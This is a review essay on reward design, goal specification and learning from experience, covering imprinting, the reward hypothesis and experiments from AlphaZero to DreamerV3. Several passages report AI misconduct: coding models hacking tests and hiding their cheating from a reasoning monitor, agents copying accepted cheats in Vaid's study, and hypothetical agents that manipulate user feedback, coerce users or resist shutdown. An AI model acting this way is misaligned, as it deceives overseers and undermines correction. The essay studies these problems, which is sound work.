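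An agent that cannot replace its model avoids the crisis but may pursue its goal in an imagined universe. *Ontology identification* describes a diamond maker that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms, as a physicist might have described them in 1900. When its instruments detect nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest explanation it can consider is a huge computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe it imagines outside the simulation. An agent that did adopt nuclear physics would still have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, makes real diamond. Such problems could begin as soon as the learner finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which is likely to happen much earlier than the discovery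 of new physics.

### How chicks learn whom to follow

Animals also have to solve the timing problem. A newly hatched chick needs to stay near its mother, but its genes cannot contain a description of that particular hen. The chick learns what she looks like by seeing her, a process called filial imprinting.

*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews laboratory work in which chicks see an artificial object in place of a hen. Researchers then give each chick a choice between that object and an unfamiliar one, and measure what share of its approach is towards the familiar one. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the chick approaches only the familiar object. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit red box or blue cylinder produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced about the same score, but showing the chick the other object the next day then weakened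 the preference less.

Imprinting also makes chicks explore. Soon after a brief exposure to an object, they prefer slightly different objects for a while, and only later settle on the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this helps a chick learn how one individual looks from different angles and in different light. Chicks that see two views of a model hen in rapid alternation later find it harder to tell the views apart, which suggests that they have classed both views as the same object.

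Much cruder preferences first get a chick to look at a hen. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness preferred to approach points of light that moved like a living animal, even when that animal was a cat, a potential predator. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists other innate preferences, including those for the colour red, objects that move by themselves and face-like shapes.

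Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a general model of how brains do this. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it favourably. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards and other training signals. He places more than 90% of the human brain's volume, including the cortex and amygdala, in the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus and brainstem in the steering subsystem.

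Genes cannot attach a reward to a learned concept, because they cannot specify which neurons will represent it. Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem therefore has simple senses of its own. A mouse's brainstem can detect a dark shape expanding overhead and make the mouse run, even if the mouse has never learned what a hawk is. Such signals can also direct learning. In a chick, a crude detector for heads and animal movement would draw it towards its mother, and the learning subsystem would then form a detailed memory of her.

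Several findings fit this division. Chicks store what they learn about the imprinted object in a part of the forebrain called the IMM, and McCabe reports that removing it from both sides of the brain before training prevents imprinting. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, however, the preference for face-like objects survives damage to the IMM, so the innate preference and the learned memory depend on at least partly separate systems. *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* also cites work linking the preference for unpredictable changes of speed to the hypothalamus and the neighbouring septum.

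Other findings fit Byrnes's model less well. The tectum is the obvious place to look for a crude visual detector, because it is the bird's counterpart of the midbrain region that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem's vision. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a comparison in which a chemical marker of neural activity in the tectum did not differ significantly between chicks that preferred a model hen and chicks that preferred a scrambled version of it. The title of *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* refers to a response to a lifelike social stimulus in chicks with no visual experience, but Byrnes places the amygdala in the part of the brain that has to learn. These results make the anatomical version of the idea less certain. They don't refute the general idea, since the detector could be elsewhere and could send signals to the amygdala, and none of these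 experiments was designed to test Byrnes's model.

The chick is an encouraging example for a designer because a few crude signals are enough for it to start learning about the right individual, provided that the most conspicuous moving animal nearby is usually its mother. In a laboratory, the same signals lead the chick to become attached to a rotating box. Its goal works in the kind of environment where natural selection tested it over a very large number of lives.

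### Which goals a reward can express

A designer who knows exactly what outcome they want may still be unable to write it as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) identified the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories.

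Their first four conditions come from the standard theory of utility. Any two gambles must be comparable, even if only as equally good, so a designer who refuses to rank justice against mercy breaks this condition. Preferences must not be circular. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate. And if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the banana.

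A goal that meets these four conditions can always be turned into a reward, by paying the learner at each step for the change in the utility of its whole history. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a limited learner or observer cannot remember. The usual kind of reward depends only on the latest step, and it requires a fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five exactly when a history that begins with step t and continues with h has the utility

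u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r is the reward for the step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. The fifth condition says that putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to collect exactly one coin in two steps. Collecting a coin on the second step is good if the robot did not collect one on the first and bad if it did, so a reward based on the latest step alone cannot express this goal. If the robot can see whether it is already carrying a coin, the designer can reward it for collecting a coin when it has none and penalise it for collecting another. The goals a reward can express therefore depend partly on what information the reward can use.

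Bowling and colleagues also cover the case where the preferences are a designer's rather than the learner's. Their theorem shows when a suitable reward exists, but it does not give the designer a way to compute usefulness from a camera signal.

### When a learner pursues something else

A reward that correctly describes the designer's goal may still produce a learner that pursues a different one. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training does not automatically make reward the learner's goal. In common training methods, a reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, it has never been rewarded for doing so and may not learn to pursue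 that.

Turner's argument does not apply to AIXI, which is designed to pursue reward, or to any planner that evaluates its plans with the reward function itself. Critics add that a learner that understands its own training could work out what earns reward and aim for it. The argument is therefore strongest for simple learners whose training shapes their habits directly.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes a case between these two. Many learners judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, which the actual reward corrects only after they carry out the plan. The estimate can be badly wrong about plans unlike any the learner has tried. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's innate reward would favour taking it, but the person's learned values count against it, and some people even take medicines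 that block the drug's effect. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but whoever designed the reward would see that the learner has altered it.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a learner remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another of their games, a program earned rewards by opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it collected more than it could use.

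The reward in CoinRun was correct, but as long as the coin is at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn a reward of 1 on exactly the same occasions. If the two goals are equally likely at the start, a thousand successes leave them equally likely, because each success was certain under both. Training therefore does not favor the designer's goal, and the program's own biases determine which one it learns. A designer can separate the two goals by moving the coin in some training levels, but only after noticing the ambiguity. For a learner that is supposed to discover things its designer does not know, nobody could list all such ambiguities in advance.

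### Passing the test without learning the subject

More often, the reward is a proxy that a learner can satisfy without doing what the designer intended. In a well-known example from 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a program that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The reward was the game's score, and the program found that it could collect points by circling in one place without finishing the race. Byrnes notes that a programmer can easily fix such a fault once somebody has seen it, either by rewarding the boat for passing markers along the course or by removing the objects that give points.

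The main examples today are language models that write code. A model often earns its reward when its program passes a set of automatic tests. It can pass them by solving the problem, by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or by changing the tests. Researchers call the last two reward hacking. This counts directly against the usefulness claim, because a model that does it earns the full reward and may learn nothing about the problem.

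*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises several recent studies of how hard reward hacking is to stop. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a second model to read a coding model's written reasoning and detect cheating. When they made the second model's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily against it, the coding model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that penalising only a model's final actions can also teach it to conceal cheating, and that the concealed cheating carries over to tasks the model has not seen. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, found that cheating learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

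Vaid's own experiments involved no training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule.

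Agents in teams could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions, given only to teams, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone with an empty file read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team agents' instructions, 4 of 68 did. The agents learned from the sentence what the system would check, although the rule still applied.

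When the file contained a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Silver and colleagues had listed watching other agents as one way a learner can get past the limits of its reward, but in this case the agents learned from one another how to pass a broken test.

Vaid considers whether agents copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it gives them a working method. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents could read an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This suggests that approval matters, but most agents still copied. In another test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the file still cheated. Rejecting bad work is therefore not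 enough to prevent cheating if other learners can still read it.

Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the shared file. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheat and no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in these networks.

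In one experiment, a single warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheats from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84, although warnings were much less effective once the file had marked the cheat as accepted. Cheating also varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

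These results also show that having the right concepts makes a goal easier to state but does not ensure that the system will pursue it. A pretrained model already has the concepts that a new learner lacks, so a designer can state its goal in ordinary language. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes contrasts this with reinforcement learners, whose reward functions have to be written in code. Vaid's agents received the rule in plain words, and most of them followed it when they worked alone. They broke it when the instructions or the file suggested that something else would count as success.

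### Treating the stated goal as evidence

One proposed remedy is for the learner to treat its reward as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on grass and dirt. Later it meets lava, which she had not considered, and if it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

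Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose rewards that work well in the tests. In symbols,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour is in the test world, judged by the true reward, and β is how skilled the robot takes the designer to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to the true reward. Alice probably does not like grass, because a reward that steers the robot away from grass would then have been a poor choice. But the tests contained no lava, so V is the same whether Alice hates lava or is indifferent to it, and the robot learns nothing about that from her choice.

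Suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, each step subtracts 1, and the robot can take 4 steps across a patch of lava or 8 steps around it. Under the reward as written, crossing the lava is worth 6 and going around is worth 2. If Alice would count the lava as a loss of 20, crossing is worth −14. A robot that assigns equal probability to these two values for crossing has an expected value of −4 for that route, so it goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their robot even more cautious by having it avoid routes whose value is very uncertain. In their simulations, this kept the robot out of the lava even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw observations.

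The same caution would keep the robot off harmless ground that Alice had forgotten to mention. That is a serious drawback for a system meant to learn by itself, since exploration consists largely of entering situations its designer did not test. The robot could ask Alice for help, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, but then its learning depends on her being available. Somebody also has to supply the set of possible true rewards that the method chooses from.

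A more ambitious proposal is for the learner to work out its goal while it learns about the world. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and chooses actions by the average

Σ P(U | evidence) × expected value of U

over all the utility functions U that it considers possible. Its goal can then become more precise as its concepts do. But the designer has to say at the start what counts as evidence about the goal, and this brings back the timing problem. *Ontology identification* considers an agent that asks its programmers whenever it is unsure. Such an agent needs a definition of "programmer", and if the definition mentions carbon atoms, a change of physics could leave it unable to find any.

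Another idea is to reward a learner from the start of training for approaching diamonds, so that its concept of a diamond and its interest in diamonds grow together, as a chick's memory of a hen grows with its attachment to her. The main objection is that a robot trained only on diamonds may learn to steer towards them but never learn to think. To make it more intelligent, the trainers would have to set problems that require thought, and the rewards for solving them could give it other goals. Imprinting suggests that a narrow signal can be enough to form one attachment, but not that the attachment will still guide the learner's behaviour once it is much more capable.

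### Rewards from the world, adjusted by the user

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. If human experts judge an agent's actions in advance, they argue, the agent cannot discover better actions than the experts can recognize. They say rewards should instead be "grounded", which means they come from the measured consequences of actions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

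Silver and Sutton accept that maximising a single measurement would not give users an agent they could direct. They propose a neural network that turns measurements into a reward according to what the user has asked for. "Improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and "help me learn Spanish" one based on exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward to increase that satisfaction. The agent optimises the measurements that make up the reward, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of autonomous learning. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

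Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the plan for directing it would fail. An agent could raise the fitness reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. It could raise the Spanish reward by bribing the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user to give good feedback. Byrnes thinks that choosing flexibly among a hundred measurements does not help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

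Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme resembles the one by Gupta and colleagues, but Gupta's outer level relies on the designer's true reward. Silver and Sutton's uses a person's reported satisfaction, which is another proxy that the agent can influence. Their scheme can correct a badly chosen measurement but not, on its own, feedback that the agent has manipulated.

How much this matters depends on whether people can still correct the agent when they find a problem. Silver and Sutton expect errors to be corrected gradually, as they are when people set goals for one another, and note that learning from physical experiments takes time. Byrnes agrees that programmers can keep finding and repairing faults for now. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee that a repair would obstruct its current goal, and may hide the fault or make itself hard to switch off. In a comment on the same essay,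 Byrnes guessed that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of models such as OpenAI's o3 without any new ideas. Vaid's results with later models suggest that this has been harder than Byrnes expected, even without an agent that resists correction.

A reward for the user's fitness over the next hour would give an agent much less reason to seize control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists, because people can be both highly capable and kind. In his view, some part of the brain's innate reward must make kindness appealing, though nobody yet knows how that part works.

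## Experiments with learners that start from nothing but a reward

Goals are much easier to state in games, because the rules already define who has won or how many points a player has. Games have therefore provided the most direct tests of the sufficiency claim. In the experiments described here, a neural network starts with random connections and receives a reward but no examples of human play, although the designers always supplied other things as well.

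### AlphaZero and the value of an equal opponent

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

AlphaZero's network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. Before each move in a training game, the program uses these outputs to guide a search through 800 simulated lines of play, and it favours the moves that the search examined most. After the game, training brings the network's estimates closer to the actual result and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves the search examined most, so later searches start from better guesses.

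AlphaZero played both sides of every training game. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. Someone who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000. During training, AlphaZero found the 12 openings most popular with human players. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. After 24 million games of shogi it beat the champion program Elmo in 90 games out of 100, and after 21 million games of Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

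In self-play, the learner always faces an equal opponent, because the opponent improves at the same rate. The learner therefore wins some games and loses others, and can learn from the results. A beginner who played only against Stockfish would lose every game and learn nothing from the results. Many tasks outside games, such as finding the cause of a disease, have no opposing side for the learner to play.

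Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge they had built into AlphaZero. It had the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to recognise the end of a game. The network's layout matched the grid of the board, and its input included details such as whether a player could still castle. The designers based the amount of randomness they added for exploration on the typical number of legal moves, and they counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

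Some of these additions mattered less than Roitblat's criticism of AlphaZero suggests. When the team replaced the board-shaped representation of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of each game to plan with and at least matched AlphaZero at all three games, but it still practised against itself in a simulator that enforced the rules.

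*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. The generality was in the learning method. The designers used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network learned nothing about Go.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Every game that AlphaZero played produced a result. In some video games, a beginner may never receive a reward at all.

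In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described an early Atari agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature*. It learned 49 games from the screen image and the score, using the same method and settings for each. After 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play, it scored at least three quarters as much as a professional games tester on 29 of them. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. To earn the first points in that game, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key. DQN explored by sometimes pressing buttons at random, which almost never produces the right sequence, so it faced much the same problem as a learner at the lock without lights.

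Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, gave two reasons learners failed at such games. They lost track of promising places they had already reached. They also kept exploring on the way back to a place, so a random step could kill them before they got there.

Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both problems. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse picture and treats moments with the same coarse picture as one place. It keeps an archive of every place reached so far and the best route to each. Go-Explore picks a place from the archive, restores the game to the moment saved for that place, and tries random actions from there. It adds any new place it reaches to the archive.

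These routes are fixed sequences of button presses, which fail if the game varies at all. In a second phase, Go-Explore therefore trains a network on the best routes, with some randomness added to the game. On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained network averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human player. On Pitfall, where earlier learners had scored nothing under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly more than the human average of 6,463.

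Knowledge of the game greatly improved the score. Ecoffet's team also ran a version that defined a place in Montezuma's Revenge by the level, the room, the player's coordinates and the keys held, so the team had to know that rooms and keys were worth tracking. This version averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million.

A cleaner comparison of methods used a simulated robot arm that had to place an object on a chosen shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and received a reward only when the object was there. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, received no reward in a billion frames, and neither did a learner with an added curiosity bonus. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves in about 20 million frames of exploration, and networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. The robot and the task reward were the same for every method, so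 the goal cannot explain the difference. This counts against the claim that an initial goal is enough, unless "general learner" means a learner with an exploration method as good as Go-Explore's.

In these tests, Go-Explore relied on simulators that can save and restore their state at any moment, so it could undo any mistake. A robot in a real kitchen can't undo breaking a plate. The strongest guarantees for ideal learners also require worlds in which no mistake is permanent. Ecoffet and colleagues tested another version that doesn't need to restore the game, but has to learn to return to earlier places by playing.

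### Diamonds in Minecraft

Each new Minecraft game puts the player in a randomly generated world, so a memorised route is useless. Finding a diamond takes many steps, and experienced players need about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples or a planned course of lessons. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

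DreamerV3 trains three networks at once. The first is a world model that predicts the next observation and reward, the second estimates the long-run reward from each situation, and the third chooses actions. The second and third learn mainly from short sequences that the world model generates, so the learner can practise many times for each step it takes in the game.

The learner received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, beginning with a log and including wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. Hafner and colleagues discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, and a minute of play has 1,200 steps, so a reward 20 minutes away had a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². A reward for the diamond alone would therefore have given the learner practically no incentive to collect its first log. The earlier items provided closer rewards, but somebody who knew how to make an iron pickaxe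 had to choose them.

The designers also made blocks easier to break, because a learner that varies its actions at random seldom holds a key down long enough to break one at normal speed. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier diamond-finding agent, VPT, first learned from recordings of human players and needed 720 processors for nine days. VPT's task was harder because it used an ordinary keyboard and mouse, so the difference in the number of processors is not due to efficiency alone.

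DreamerV3 also learned more than 150 other tasks, including Atari games and robot control, using the same settings for all of them, and it generally outperformed methods designed for each kind of task. This comes close to a fair test of the sufficiency claim because the designers fixed the learner in advance and changed only the environment and the reward. However, DreamerV3 started each task with a new network.

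Hafner's team then tested where DreamerV3's knowledge came from. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the rewards or the observations from shaping the world model's internal description of the game. Performance depended mostly on the observations, which the model learns to compress and reconstruct. This is good evidence for the reply to Turing that a learner need not get all its information from rewards. It also means that much of what DreamerV3 knew came from a second objective its designers gave it, which was to reconstruct what it observed.

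Go-Explore's exploration phase found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games on which Ecoffet's team tried it, so Atari no longer offers an obvious next challenge. Jeff Clune, one of Go-Explore's inventors, told Scientific American (2025) that a bigger target in Minecraft would be killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, which obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play, without practising in the game. It got most of its knowledge from videos that did not show which keys the player had pressed. This is a considerable achievement, but it does not test whether a learner can start from nothing.

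### Generated tasks and discovered learning rules

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tried to train one agent for a much wider range of tasks. The team built XLand, a simulated playground with ramps, blocks, balls and other players. A program generated tasks by combining landscapes with simple conditions, such as having a purple cube near a yellow ball. The agent received a description of its goal and earned a reward while the condition held.

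Another program selected tasks that the current agent found neither too easy nor too hard. Over five generations, agents encountered about 3.4 million different tasks in 4,000 worlds, and each agent trained for 200 billion steps. The final agents earned rewards on nearly all of a set of tasks they had never seen, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent did not know how to reach its goal, it often moved objects around until the goal was met.

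This is better evidence of broad learning than success at a single game, because the designers tested the same trained agent on new goals. The tests still used the objects and physics of the training worlds. The agent's range of experience came from a task generator that kept supplying new goals and a selection program that kept their difficulty suitable, as a teacher might, rather than from pursuing one initial goal.

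Other DeepMind researchers tried to remove a different part of the designer's work. People normally write the learning rule, but in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer find it.

Many agents trained in different games, while a second network served as their learning rule, determining how each agent adjusted its policy and predictions. An outer process changed this network so that the agents would earn more reward. The agents also learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had defined, some of which signalled that a large reward was coming. The rule discovered from 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games. It also outperformed leading methods on a set of 16 games not used to discover it. Another rule, discovered from 103 environments, did even better on unfamiliar tests.

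This is a small-scale working example of the two nested loops that Dupoux and colleagues propose. The learning method can come from rewards and worlds instead of a programmer, and a wider range of worlds can yield a more general method. People still chose the games, the kind of network and the form a rule could take, and they wrote the outer process that improved the rule.

### What the designers supplied

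All these learners received much more than a reward, but the additions varied.

| Learner | Reward | Supplied in the learner | Supplied in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win, draw or loss | Search method, board-shaped network, rules for use in planning | Perfect simulator, an opponent of equal strength |
| DQN | Game score | Network suited to images, memory of past play, random exploration | Frequent points in most games, unlimited restarts |
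| Go-Explore | Game score, or success at placing an object | Archive of places, a way of grouping similar moments | Ability to restore any saved moment |
| DreamerV3 | Game score or task success; 12 milestones in Minecraft | World model with its own training objective, settings tested across many tasks | Easier block-breaking in Minecraft, restarts |
| XLand agents | Meeting the stated condition | Network that takes in a description of the goal | Millions of generated tasks, selection by difficulty |
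| Machine-discovered rule | Game score | Form of the rule, outer process to improve it | 57 or 103 training environments |

In a 2026 lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that building in what people know is satisfying in the short term but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". Go-Explore illustrates the short-term benefit, since knowledge of rooms and keys multiplied its score by about 40. AlphaZero supports his claim about the longer term, because it beat a chess program that contained decades of human expertise.

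The table suggests a limit to this argument. Designers have removed a lot of knowledge about particular subjects, such as chess openings and hand-written ways of judging a position, but not yet the need for a convenient place to practise. Every learner in the table trained in a simulator, where it could fail millions of times without much consequence and the reward could be calculated at once.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

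Silver and Sutton have each founded a company that depends on learning from experience going much further than this. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has raised $1.1 billion and aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Junhyuk Oh will lead that work. Ineffable appears to have published no experimental results yet, so the evidence for its plan is mainly its founders' earlier work at DeepMind.

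Huang and Lin set a very high standard for success. They hope Silver's superlearner will progress from elementary movements to intellectual breakthroughs, rediscovering human achievements such as language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Rediscovery would be a useful test because people could recognise the results. If a system that had never seen human mathematics proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, any mathematician could check the proof.

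The strength of such a proof as evidence for the sufficiency claim would depend on the world in which the learner found it. If that world contained a proof checker and rewarded each new theorem, its designers would already have supplied logic and a reason to use it. Ineffable would therefore have to publish the design of the world and the learner's starting state along with the discoveries. The evidence would be much stronger if the same learner also made discoveries in worlds that its designers had not built to lead to them.

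Sutton and Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which they announced in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* says the lab wants to develop intelligence from experience instead of large data sets. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, which presents a learning method called NetworkIDBD.

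The method is meant to keep a learner from fitting noise. Suppose a learner predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a lottery number. After each error, an ordinary method adjusts the weights of both inputs, so it keeps reacting to the lottery number. IDBD, the older method that NetworkIDBD builds on, learns a separate step size for each weight. The step size grows when corrections to a weight tend to point in the same direction, as they do for today's temperature, and shrinks when they conflict, as they do for the lottery number. In Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern, while the ordinary method fit the noise. This could let continual learning require much less computation, but the result concerns prediction and does not show an agent acquiring broad skills from a goal.

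Sutton's larger plan is the Oak architecture, which he presented in a talk of the same name. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists five steps that the agent repeats. The agent creates a new feature, which is something it can detect about its situation, and sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about. It then learns to solve the problem, learns to predict what the solution leads to, and uses these predictions to plan. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the feature might be holding a key. An agent that formed this feature by itself could create the kind of milestone that DreamerV3's designers had to provide, if it could tell which of its many possible features were worth pursuing.

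Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. An agent could meet that target while doing only one narrow job, so to succeed it would also have to keep gaining skills without losing old ones. Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, but Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that this problem is "totally curable".

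The two companies disagree about where a learner's experience should come from. Ineffable plans to construct a world for its learner, whereas Sutton and Javed, in keeping with their big world hypothesis, call the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, a learner trained in a constructed world would have to keep learning after it left, when it could no longer return to saved moments or fail millions of times with little consequence.

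## Experiments with learners rewarded for learning or setting their own goals

DQN made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge because it never scored a point. In such cases, a designer can reward the learner for learning. The program calculates this intrinsic reward from the learner's predictions, memory or influence on its surroundings, so the reward can begin at the first step and requires no task. If one intrinsic reward worked in every world, a designer could give a general learner the single goal of learning and let it choose what to learn about, which would strongly support the sufficiency claim.

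Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, compares such rewards with hunger. Hunger comes back whenever the body runs short of energy, but the reward for learning a particular thing tends to disappear for good once the learner knows it. The learner therefore has to keep finding new things to learn. Its knowledge becomes useful only later, if some task requires it.

### Five ways to reward learning

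| Reward | Formula | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty count | 1/√(N + 1) | Reaching a situation the learner has met only N times before |
| Prediction error | (predicted outcome − actual outcome)² | Outcomes the learner predicts badly |
| Learning progress | error of old model − error of updated model | Outcomes the learner is getting better at predicting |
| Information gain | Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)] | Observations that change the learner's beliefs about which world w it is in, from q to p |
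| Empowerment | max I(A; S′) | Being where different actions A lead to distinguishable situations S′ |

In the last formula, I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later situation reveals about the action. The learner may choose its actions to make this number as large as possible. A switch with four positions that each light a different lamp gives an empowerment of 2 bits. If all four positions light the same lamp, the empowerment is zero. Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the learner has anything left to find out, so the first switch still gives 2 bits after the learner understands it perfectly. Information gain, which Orseau's knowledge-seeking version of AIXI maximises, falls to zero at that point.

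Rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress look similar but can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose a learner predicts numbers that are always 0 or 1, and starts by predicting 0.5. A television shows 0 or 1 at random, so 0.5 remains the best prediction and the squared error is 0.25 every time. A button always produces a 1. The first press also gives an error of 0.25, but if the learner then corrects its prediction to 1, later presses give no error. A learner rewarded for prediction error will press the button once and then watch the television forever. A learner rewarded for progress earns 0.25 from the button and nothing from the television, and then has to find something else to learn.

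Researchers call this the noisy television problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. That year he also proposed rewarding improvement in the learner's model instead.

### Curiosity in games

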